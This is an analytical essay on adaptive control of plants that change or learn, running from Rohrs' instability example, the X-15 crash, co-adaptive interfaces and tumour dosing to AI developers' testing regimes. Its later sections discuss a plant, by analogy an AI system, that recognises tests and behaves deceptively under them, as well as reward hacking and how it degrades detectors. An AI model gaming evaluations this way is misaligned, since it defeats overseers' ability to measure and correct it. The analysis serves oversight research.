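In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, showed that a neglected part can destabilise an adaptive loop even if the part is small and fast. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used a plant that looks first-order:

dy/dt = −y + 2v

The designer assumes that v is the controller's input u. In fact the input passes through a fast stage first:

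d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229 v = 229 u

Here v follows u with a lag of about 0.13 time units, while y takes about one time unit to respond. The controller is the model-reference scheme described earlier, u = θ₁r − θ₂y, and the reference model is dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. If the plant were first-order, the loop would be stable for any θ₂ above −0.5, however large. With the fast stage included, the loop becomes unstable once θ₂ exceeds about 17.

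The simplest of their simulations has a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3 in the measured output. The reference model's output is zero, so the tracking error equals the measured output, which settles at 3/(1 + 2θ₂). With γ = 1, the adjustment rule becomes

dθ₂/dt = [3/(1 + 2θ₂)]²

The right-hand side is never negative, so θ₂ can only rise. The rule responds to any remaining error by strengthening the feedback. Starting from 0.65, θ₂ passes 17 after about 800 time units. By then the measured output is within 0.09 of its target, so the loop appears to work best just before it fails. In the simulation, the output settled at a small error for a long time and then became unstable. Halving the disturbance quadruples the time to failure but does not prevent it.

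The same drift occurs with a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance, at every frequency that Rohrs and colleagues tried. At 16.1 radians per time unit, the system can also become unstable in a second, faster way. The plant delays signals of that frequency by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the oscillation. A command that contains this frequency is enough to trigger this instability, but a command with a slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per time unit did not trigger it.

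In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". The 1985 version accepts their use where an operator can switch to a known stable backup or has some other safety net.

### The repairs and what they assume

In a reply printed directly after the 1985 paper, Åström argued that the failure comes from the same drift as bursting, because a constant command cannot determine two parameters. A slow and sufficiently large sine wave in the command determines both. If the command does not vary enough, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting, which Åström summed up in the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps but called it no panacea, because it has to be strong at low frequencies to outweigh the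 destabilising effects, and even then the loop may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

The other family of replies, as Annaswamy and Fradkov describe, changed the adjustment rule itself. Leakage, for example, adds a pull towards zero:

dθ₂/dt = [3/(1 + 2θ₂)]² − 0.01 θ₂

Now θ₂ settles at about 5.8, far below the limit of 17. Slower adaptation is another safeguard. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović showed that an adaptive loop's region of stability depends on how much faster the neglected dynamics are than the modelled ones.

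These repairs work if the designer has a rough idea of what the fitted model leaves out. Rohrs and colleagues also simulated a slower, less damped fast stage, d²v/dt² + 8 dv/dt + 100 v = 100 u. It lowers the limit on θ₂ from 17 to about 4.4, so the leakage that kept the first plant stable lets the second go unstable. If a plant acquires such a part after the designer has tuned the leakage, its behavior shows no sign of the problem while θ₂ is small. A new part can also be slow. The hidden state z in the earlier example fades by only 10% per step, more slowly than a well-controlled x, so a proof that assumes the hidden part is much faster than x does not cover it.

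According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the 1980s. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, derive robustness to unmodelled dynamics from a smooth form of projection. Their result covers unchanging linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

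### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 crash of 1967 is often cited as an example of what happens when an adaptive controller meets a situation it wasn't designed for, and the record partly supports this. Only the third X-15 had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised the feedback gains for pitch, roll and yaw until an oscillation began, then lowered them again. This kept each gain as high as stability allowed without any table of flight conditions, and pilots rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

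A minute after launch on 15 November, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment, which nobody had tested for high altitude, began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system. The disturbance lasted almost three minutes, and the heading then drifted. According to NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, the control room had no display of heading, and controllers told Adams that he was in "real good shape" shortly before he entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

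Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet and was diving upside down, with a good chance of pulling out. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. As the aircraft fell into denser air, each movement of a control surface had more effect, so the controller needed to lower its gain, but the oscillation prevented this. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

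Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, attribute the break-up to loads from this oscillation, and add that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. They attribute the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, and think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think the oscillation probably would not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. The original accident board put more weight on the pilot, citing distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. The adaptive controller therefore destroyed an aircraft that had already lost control and partly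 regained it. The evidence that it contributed to the earlier spin is weaker. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the flight the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modelled the electrical disturbance as one control surface losing 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees off heading, spun and developed the limit cycle, much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same failure, and they conclude that it would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely.

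This conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation showed. The 80% loss is an assumption that produces similar symptoms, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The new controller's equations also contain an unknown factor for lost effectiveness and a known limit on how far each surface can move. The simulated failure changed the value of an unknown parameter within a structure the designers had anticipated. A failure outside that structure would be a harder test. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) extends the analysis with a controller that also schedules its gains by flight condition.

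### Banks of fitted models

An adaptive controller can hold several models and choose among them instead of adjusting one fitted model. Stephen Morse developed this approach, supervisory control, in the 1990s. Each model has a controller designed for it, and a supervisor tracks how well each model predicts the plant's output. The supervisor applies the controller for the model that predicts best, waiting a minimum time between changes because fast switching can cause instability. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) distinguishes this design from supervisors that evaluate the controllers directly.

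Kumpati Narendra and Jeyendran Balakrishnan scored each candidate model by its current error plus a sum of past errors that gives older errors less weight. They combined many fixed models, which respond quickly after a jump, with adaptive ones that can settle on values between the fixed ones. A jump to parameter values near those of any candidate then causes only a short transient.

If no candidate matches the plant, the one that predicts best can still have a controller that destabilises it. Suppose the bank holds two first-order candidates, a = 1.1 and a = 2.2, and the plant has the hidden state z. Under the controller for a = 1.1, deviations eventually grow by 10% per step. The candidate a = 2.2 then predicts them exactly, so the supervisor switches to its controller. Deviations now change sign at every step and still grow by 10%, and the candidate a = 1.1 predicts them exactly. The supervisor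 can switch between the two forever. Adding more first-order candidates, fixed or adaptive, doesn't help, because no constant gain stabilises this plant.

Some designs guarantee stability for plants slightly outside the bank of candidates. Kjellqvist and Rantzer treat the choice among a finite set of linear plants as a game against an opponent, as Rantzer did in his work on dual control, and obtain a limit γ on how much the loop amplifies disturbances. A neglected part of the plant acts as an extra disturbance driven by the state, and the loop stays stable if that part amplifies the state by less than 1/γ. With γ = 2.76, the value in Rantzer's scalar example, the neglected part may amplify by at most 0.36. The hidden state z amplifies a steady x by 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so no such guarantee would cover it. The candidates can differ in structure, as long as the designer has thought of each one.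 For example, Kjellqvist and Rantzer control a pair of plants that react almost identically to fast inputs and in opposite directions to slow ones.

### Testing controllers instead of fitted models

In unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao published in 1997, the supervisor drops the fitted models altogether. It keeps a list of candidate controllers and a performance requirement, and deletes each controller that the recorded data show to be inadequate. A controller doesn't have to run to fail this test. Suppose that a candidate would apply u = k(r − x) for a command r. For any recorded state x and input u, the command that would have led this candidate to the same input is

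r̃ = x + u/k

The supervisor computes this fictitious command for the whole record. If the recorded states violate the requirement for that command, the candidate would have failed too, so the supervisor deletes it.

On the plant with the hidden state, every constant gain eventually fails. When a gain is in use and the command is zero, the fictitious command is also zero, so a growing state violates any sensible requirement. A list of only constant gains therefore runs empty, which tells the operator that no candidate works, whereas the bank of fitted models would keep switching. But the state can grow large during the search. If ten candidates each took ten steps to fail and deviations grew by 10% per step, a deviation would grow about 14,000-fold before the list ran out. If the list includes the controller with memory from the start of this section, the method can find it without any model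 of z. Later work by Safonov and colleagues guarantees stability if at least one candidate can stabilise the plant and the performance measure always detects instability.

A controller that failed last year may be the right one after the plant has grown, so the supervisor has to restore deleted candidates from time to time and test them again.

### Fitted models that last one step

Michel Fliess and Cédric Join take the opposite course in what they call model-free control. They use a very simple local model and replace it almost immediately. A discrete version for the scalar plant is

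x(t+1) = x(t) + F + b u(t)

F is the combined effect of everything the controller doesn't model, including disturbances and hidden parts. The controller computes F = x(t) − x(t−1) − b u(t−1) from the last transition, then applies u(t) = −[x(t) + F]/b.

This controller stabilises the plant with the hidden state. Deviations eventually shrink by about 13% per step, although the controller gets information about z only through its effect on the last transition. It works because z changes little from one step to the next, so the old value of F is still nearly right. If the influence of x on z rises from 0.2 to more than about 1.03, F changes too much within a step and the loop becomes unstable.

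The designer lists no candidates here, so the plant can't fall outside the list. The method instead assumes that the controller can measure and act faster than the hidden parts can change. The controller also needs the sign and rough size of b, which a new part can alter. Because it discards F after each step, it never accumulates evidence that the plant has a new part, and its behaviour can't be used to predict what the plant will do at a larger deviation.

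### Data can refute a fitted model but never confirm it

In 1992, Roy Smith and John Doyle devised a precise test of whether a fitted model is adequate. The engineer specifies the model, a limit on the noise and a limit on the size of the neglected dynamics. The test checks whether some combination of noise and neglected dynamics within those limits could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the data refute the model. If one could, the model is consistent with the data, but other models may be too, so engineers call this model invalidation.

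Refuting a model structure requires inputs that bring out its errors. With the gain at 2.4, data from the plant with the hidden state settle into a pattern that the first-order model with a = 2.28 and b = 0.5 fits. After the gain switches to 4.57, no first-order model with b = 0.5 fits both sets of data. If b is also free, the model with a = 3.59 and b = 1.04 fits both, although the true values are 1.2 and 0.5. The gain calculated from that model is 3.44, and the model predicts that deviations will vanish. Instead they grow by 3% per step, and only the data from this third gain refute the first-order structure. Data from one well-behaved controller may never do so.

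An engineer can also make a model fit the data by allowing more noise, which affects safety. Noise that doesn't depend on the state cannot destabilise a fixed linear control loop, but neglected dynamics can. If the engineer attributes unexplained error to noise when it comes from a hidden part of the plant, the calculated stability margin will be too large.

### Plants that gain components by design

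Operators deliberately add parts to some plants, such as new generators to a power grid. In 2009 Jakob Stoustrup set out a research programme for such cases, called plug-and-play control. In a scheme that Stefano Riverso, Marcello Farina and Giancarlo Ferrari-Trecate published in 2013, a new subsystem may join the network only if a local calculation finds a controller for it that tolerates its neighbours' influence.

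A simple version of such a test takes the factor by which each part's deviation carries over to the next step and adds the strengths of all the influences on that part. If every sum is below 1, the largest deviation in the network shrinks. For the hidden state z the sum is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so this cautious test would reject it, even though a controller with memory can hold the combined plant. The test also requires someone to report the new part and supply a model of its dynamics and its links to the rest. A generator's owner can do this before the generator is connected, but nobody has such a model of an AI system's persistent memory.

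When a new part appears without notice, the fitted model's order can grow with the data. Lei Guo, Dawei Huang and Edward Hannan analysed least-squares fits of growing order in 1990 for plants of infinite order, which no finite model captures fully. Adding terms always improves the fit to past data, so the engineer needs a rule for when to stop. Under Hirotugu Akaike's 1974 criterion, the engineer adds a coefficient only if it lowers the logarithm of the average squared error by more than 2/N, where N is the number of measurements. That error must fall by about 0.2% with 1,000 measurements and about 10% with 20.

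When a plant keeps changing, the estimator must forget old data, which keeps N small. The second-order model of the earlier plant has three more coefficients than the refitted first-order model, so with a memory of 20 steps it must cut the squared error by about 26% to be selected. Under good control, the hidden part may account for less of the error than that. The extra coefficients also require more varied inputs, since one sine wave determines only two of the four coefficients. An estimator that forgets quickly enough to follow changing parameters can therefore have too little data to detect that the plant has gained a part.

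## What if the plant learns from being controlled?

Most of the theory so far covers plants that would change in the same way under any controller. But a person's brain adapts to the device it operates, a drug selects for cells that survive it, and people change their behaviour when paid to. When a plant responds to control like this, acting on a fitted model of it can make the model wrong.

### A fixed point of joint adaptation

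Under outside drift, the plant's parameters θ move by amounts that do not depend on the inputs. If the plant learns from being controlled, they follow a rule G that includes the inputs, as in the earlier example a(t+1) = a(t) + q u(t)²:

θ(t+1) = G(θ(t), u(t))

In the scalar plant, suppose that a settles at some value R(k) when the controller holds its gain at k. A certainty-equivalence controller estimates this value and sets its gain to a/b. The two stop adapting at a fixed point, where

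a* = R(k*) and k* = a*/b

Let b = 0.5 and R(k) = 1 + 0.3k, so stronger feedback makes the plant more unstable. The controller starts with k = 2, the correct gain for a = 1. The plant moves to a = 1.6, the controller raises k to 3.2, the plant moves to a = 1.96, and so on until both settle at a = 2.5 and k = 5. With R(k) = 1 + 0.6k, a rises from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, with each increase 20% larger than the last. The controller's estimate is exact in every round, but acting on it causes the next change. After each change, the closed-loop factor equals the increase in a, which is always above 1 in this second case, so the state diverges.

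A faster and more accurate estimator always helps when the plant drifts for outside reasons. When the plant learns from being controlled, a better estimator isn't enough, because the controller needs to know the whole function R and data from one gain give only one point on it. Economists face a version of this problem, called the Lucas critique, because relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

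### Users and decoders that adapt together

A brain–machine interface uses a program called a decoder to translate signals from a user's body into commands for a device, such as a cursor. Many decoders keep adjusting to the user while the user is also learning, which engineers call co-adaptation. Here the decoder is the controller and the user is the plant.

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, models this as a game between two learners. In the simplest case, the target is at 1, the user turns it into a signal U, and the decoder multiplies the signal by D, so the cursor lands at DU. Each side pays for the cursor's error and for its own effort:

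user's cost = (1 − DU)² + λU²

decoder's cost = (1 − DU)² + λD²

If λ is below 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives two useful fixed points, U = D = √(1 − λ) and U = D = −√(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, the cursor covers 90% of the distance in both cases. A decoder with the "wrong" sign therefore does no harm, because the user can learn to reverse the signal. If λ is above 1, the effort outweighs the benefit and both gains go to zero.

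Whether the pair reaches a fixed point depends on how fast they learn. Suppose each side updates its gain by gradient descent on its own cost, with λ = 0.1. Near the fixed point, either learner settles if its learning rate is below 1 and the other's gain stays constant. If both learn at the same rate, they settle only when that rate is below 0.56, because each corrects the full error and together they overshoot. If the user's rate is 0.9, the decoder's must be below 0.15.

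In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri tested the predictions with muscle signals from 14 people, who learned to track a moving target on a screen through an adaptive decoder. Their tracking improved with practice. The decoder's learning rate affected performance, but its starting values did not. Increasing the decoder's effort penalty changed how much effort users made but not how well they tracked.

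The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports a similar limit for brain signals. Completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, but with occasional adjustments users become about as skilled as they would with a fixed decoder.

It is less clear whether the decoder should adapt at all. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot beat the best fixed decoder paired with a user who learns optimally. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that co-adaptation can outperform a fixed decoder under different, mild assumptions. Merel and colleagues' comparison assumes that the designer can pick the best decoder in advance, which requires knowing how the user will learn.

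Estimating how a user learns is subject to the identification problem of closed loops. Madduri's team estimated each user's response by regressing muscle signals on target and cursor positions over short windows. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) proves that different users can produce the same estimates. His construction is narrow because it relies on changes that average out within a window or on data that vary too little. A more practical worry is that changing the decoder also changes which positions occur. Suppose a user always responds to a deviation x with x − 0.1x³. A regression gives a slope of 0.9 if the deviations have size 1 and 0.6 if they have size 2, so the user seems to adapt without having changed. Waggoner proposes adding random probes to the decoder, which serve the same purpose as a test signal in ordinary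 identification.

Even a cooperative user can spoil the measurement. In the experiments of *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, a program estimated pain from activity in the insula, a brain region, and used the estimate to control a treatment. When people tried to help, for instance by raising their brain activity, the insula's activity became a less accurate signal of pain. Their effort also activated the brain's own system for regulating pain. Training an AI system against detected reward hacks could likewise make the detector less accurate.

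### When the person and the machine want different things

In Madduri's game, both sides want the cursor on the target. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied games in which the two sides have different aims. A person chose a number h by moving a mouse or finger, and a machine chose a number m that the person could not see. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, which depended on both numbers, and the person tried to minimize it. Each of three experiments had 20 participants.

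The machine's cost was ½m² − hm + h², so its best reply to any h is m = h, and its ideal outcome is h = m = 0. To see how the way the machine adapts matters, suppose the person's cost is (h − 1)² + m², a simpler formula than the one in the experiments.

| Machine's behaviour | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts slowly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adapts almost at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
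| Commits to m = 3h | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.025 |

If the machine adapts slowly, the person treats m as fixed and chooses h = 1, and the machine eventually follows. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. If the machine adapts quickly, m moves with h, so the person learns to choose the best point on the line m = h. If the machine commits to penalizing large values of h, the person's best response moves close to the machine's ideal.

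The participants behaved much as the theory predicts. In the first experiment, the machine used seven adaptation rates. As the rate increased from the slowest to the fastest, the outcome shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the equilibrium in which the person leads. In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials and moved towards the one with the lower cost to itself, without estimating what the participants wanted. By the end, its cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, which left the participants worse off.

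In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it, chose the best policy for that estimate, and repeated the process as the person adapted. The estimates were accurate, and the pair moved towards a fixed point at which each side's model of the other is correct. But this shift benefited the participants and raised the machine's cost, because the machine chose each policy without allowing for how the person's response would change. In the third experiment, the machine measured the effect of its policy after the person had adapted.

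### Populations that evolve under control

Evolution can change how a population responds even if no individual learns. *The value of monitoring to control evolving populations* (Fischer, Vazquez-Garcia and Mustonen, 2014) first considers a population with two variants, A and B, in which A reproduces faster and would normally displace B. The controller tries to keep both variants alive and can reverse A's advantage. If it always knows A's share x, the best rule is to favour A while x is below a threshold and B once x is above it.

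In their example, A would displace B in about 0.1 time units without control, where one unit is as many generations as the population has members. With perfect monitoring and a threshold of 0.644, both variants survive for 8,000 units on average. But if the controller measures x only every 0.1 units and holds its setting in between, a single interval of full pressure against A cuts its share from 64% to about 20%, ignoring chance. Such swings bring the population close to losing a variant. Fischer and colleagues get better results by pushing x towards a safe value and then cancelling the advantage until the next measurement. As measurements become rarer, the best safe value moves towards one half, where the population is furthest from losing either variant.

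They then model a tumour with drug-sensitive and resistant cells. In one setting, resistant cells die without the drug. A controller that knows the number of each type can first let one type take over and then switch to the condition that kills it. This removed the tumour in close to 90% of 1,000 simulations. Fixed on-off cycles with the best possible timing succeeded in almost 70%, and continuous treatment was only slightly better than none.

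Doctors usually see only a tumour's total size, but its response to a drug reveals something about its composition. Suppose the drug shrinks the sensitive population by 10% per step while the resistant population grows by 5%. If the whole tumour shrinks by 4% in one step, 40% of it was resistant when the step began. Each dose is therefore also a probe, as in dual control. The calculation requires both growth rates, and Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows the dynamics of real cancers in such detail.

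#### The prostate cancer trial

*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results of a trial based on this idea. Abiraterone blocks the production of testosterone, which most of these cancer cells need. Under standard dosing, the cancer progresses after a median of about 16.5 months. Doctors in the trial stopped the drug when a patient's PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks the number of cancer cells, had fallen by half, and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

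*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compares the long-term results of 17 trial patients with those of 16 patients from the same hospital who met the entry criteria but chose continuous treatment.

| | Adaptive dosing | Continuous dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
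| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still without progression at the cutoff | 4 | 0 |

Patients on adaptive dosing went without the drug for 46% of the time on average. The differences between the groups are large, but patients weren't randomly assigned, so those who chose the trial may have differed in ways the records don't show. The definition of progression also favours the trial group. If a patient's cancer progressed while he was off the drug, he restarted it and could resume the cycles, and only progression during treatment ended his time in the trial. That definition doesn't affect the survival figures. The estimated risk of death was 0.41 times that of the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.83. That interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, which is weaker evidence than the reported p < 0.001.

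An earlier randomised trial compared intermittent with continuous hormone therapy in patients whose cancer still responded to castration, and found neither superior. Zhang and colleagues argue, based on their simulations, that the eight months of continuous treatment at the start of the trial nearly wiped out the sensitive cells.

Their strategy needs those cells because they compete with the resistant ones. In the fitted model, the number of resistant cells x_R depends on the number of sensitive cells x_S through

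dx_R/dt = r x_R [1 − (x_R + α x_S)/10,000]

where α measures how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones. While there are few resistant cells, they decline if x_S is above 10,000/α. Before the trial, the researchers assumed α = 2, which puts this level at 5,000. The patients' data later gave α ≈ 6, which lowers it to about 1,700. Treatment pushes the sensitive population towards 1,000, so the resistant cells grow if it lasts too long.

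With α = 2, simulations predicted that the cancer would escape after 2 to 20 cycles. With α = 6, well-timed cycles can drive the resistant population close to zero. Zhang and colleagues think most trial patients still progressed because doctors stopped the drug too late. The doctors waited for scans, and some patients' PSA fell below a tenth of its original level. In the simulations, stopping after a 20% fall in PSA works better than waiting for 50%. But the researchers fitted a single α for all patients after the fact, so only a new trial with prompt stopping can test this explanation.

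### Steering agents with rewards

Payments can also steer a group of learners. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator that adds payments to a game without knowing exactly how the players learn. The main example is the Stag Hunt. If both players hunt, each gets 5. If both gather, each gets 2. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. When the other player hunts with probability p, hunting yields 5p on average and gathering yields 2 + 2p, so hunting is better only if p is above 2/3. At p = 1/3, gathering is better by 1, so a payment above 1 for hunting makes hunting the better choice. Once p has passed 2/3, the mediator can stop paying, because the players then move on their own to mutual hunting, which is a fixed point.

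Huang and colleagues assume that the players are Markovian, meaning that their next policy depends only on their present policy and the present rewards:

π(t+1) is drawn from f(π(t), r + u(t))

π is the players' policy, r is the game's own rewards and u is the payments. The mediator doesn't know f, but it has a finite list of candidates that includes f. It can simulate every candidate in advance, but it has only one attempt with the real players.

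When the list of candidates is short, the mediator keeps a probability for each one and learns in simulation which payments to make for each combination of policy and probabilities. This is Feldbaum's method of treating beliefs as part of the state. In one test, the players' learning rate averaged either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator had 500 steps. The table gives the total payments and the share of runs that came close enough to mutual hunting.

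| Mediator's strategy | True rate 0.7 | True rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Uses its beliefs | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

A strategy that wrongly assumes the plant learns quickly usually fails, and one that wrongly assumes it learns slowly wastes money. The belief-based strategy comes close to the right choice in both cases.

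When the list of candidates is long, the mediator first experiments to find the most likely one and then treats it as correct. Huang and colleagues tested this on ten "avaricious" players, some of whom learn more slowly when payments exceed a threshold. Each player could be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Small payments don't distinguish the types because all types respond to them the same way. Planned experiments identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300. This is persistent excitation again, but here the large payments needed to identify the types also slow the learning the mediator wants.

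For a common type of learner, Huang and colleagues prove that payments can bring the players as close as desired to the target, given enough time and a high enough limit on payments. They also steered players controlled by neural networks while observing only the players' recent behaviour. They report that a 2023 paper by a different Zhang and colleagues lets players use their whole history, as long as their average loss from not playing the best fixed action goes to zero. The mediator can then steer the players' average behaviour over an endless game. A 2024 paper by Canyakmaz and colleagues also handles unknown learning rules, but it explores with random payments.

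### Aims, memory and speed

The plant's learning can help even a poor controller if both have the same objective. A user can adapt to a decoder with reversed signs, an error that would be disastrous with a plant that cannot learn. But the controller needs a signal that keeps its meaning, and in the pain experiments the users' efforts degraded that signal.

If the aims conflict, control depends on how predictably the plant responds. A tumour's growth conflicts with the doctor's aim, but selection depends only on present conditions. It doesn't preserve resistant cells for the next round of treatment, so withdrawing the drug lets sensitive cells displace them. The participants in the third bar experiment were steerable because they kept minimising their own cost. A controller can still work on a plant with memory if the relevant parts of the past are known and can be measured or inferred, as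 with the tumour's composition.

The speed of learning matters whether or not the plant and controller have the same aims. In the scalar example, the joint adaptation diverges if each change in the gain causes too large a change in the plant. In the interface model, two cooperative learners overshoot when both are fast. In the evolving population, the controller loses a variant if it measures too rarely. A plant that learns faster as it gains capabilities could therefore leave the stable region even if its aims stay the same.

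### A plant that anticipates the controller

All of these controllers rely on the plant reacting to what has already happened. A plant that anticipates reacts to the controller's whole rule, including what the controller would do in response to each possible behaviour. The equation for its parameters becomes

θ(t+1) = G(θ(t), u(t), C)

where C is the plant's own model of the controller. The plant can then choose its behaviour during a test according to what the controller will do with the result.

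In Huang and colleagues' results, a mediator that mistakes fast learners for slow ones pays them 8.2 instead of 5.6, about 46% more. Players who understood this could gain by learning slowly until the mediator had classified them. Markovian players can't do this, because their next policy doesn't depend on the payments they expect later. Even the avaricious players follow a fixed rule, which is why 30 steps are enough to identify it.

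More excitation doesn't solve this problem, because a plant that recognises a test can produce data that look informative but describe only its behaviour under test. Random timing helps only if the plant cannot tell tests from ordinary operation. If it can, the controller has to choose a rule under which the plant gains nothing by misleading it, which requires knowing the plant's objective. Any list of candidate plants must include some that imitate others during tests, and no test data can separate a perfect imitator from the plant it imitates.

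Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person could counter the machine by reasoning about its policy, the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on indefinitely. They did not see this escalation in their experiments and suggest that computational limits in both the people and the machine may explain why. Those limits loosen as a plant gains capabilities.

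## How are AI systems measured and corrected as their capabilities grow?

AI developers already run a kind of control loop. They measure their systems by testing them and monitoring them as they run. Forecasts and written safety arguments take the place of the fitted model, and the control inputs are further training, limits on access, and pauses. An alert about a running system can arrive within minutes, but a full risk assessment takes months.

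### What stands in for the fitted model

The first version of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, from 2023, included something like a robust-control margin. Tests had to show that a system would stay below a danger threshold even if its effective compute grew sixfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. The 2024 version replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further training would change the results.

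The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) requires regular Risk Reports that review past decisions and safeguards, but it does not require Anthropic to check how accurate its earlier forecasts were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the forecast errors are. Whether feedback can keep up with growing capabilities depends more on those errors than on the average growth rate.

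The reports work like safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) on eight claims. One is that the systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic systems, which in control terms means using data from an older plant to describe a newer one. A third is that the list of threats is sufficient, meaning that there are no dangerous unmodelled dynamics. Anthropic's stated limitations include that capabilities may change suddenly with scale and that systems may recognise tests more often than it believes.

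It can be hard to tell from a measurement whether AI has crossed a capability threshold, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. METR estimates Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.9, but the interval around that estimate includes values above and below 2, so it is unclear whether progress has doubled in speed.

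In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It argues that such a trend may simply continue. But suppose that AI doubles the pace of research while a shortage of computing power halves it. The measured rate stays the same, then doubles when the shortage ends, even if the AI systems have not improved. Growth in a controlled system can go undetected in the same way when two of its parameters rise together.

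### When must a developer test again?

The early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied new tests mainly to computing power and elapsed time.

| Framework | Trigger for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
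| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after training |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests because the three-month schedule made teams test often at the expense of thoroughness. It had finished one round three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. Choosing an estimator's memory length involves the same trade-off.

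Anthropic's policy no longer includes the compute multiple. It now commits the company to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a system "significantly more capable" than all those whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a system in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A report may describe conditions up to 30 days before publication, so its contents can be seven months old when the next one appears. In seven months, METR's time horizons would double at the slowest measured rate and grow fivefold at the fastest. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document of test results, with each release, so the gap between reports matters most for internal systems and for capability gains after release.

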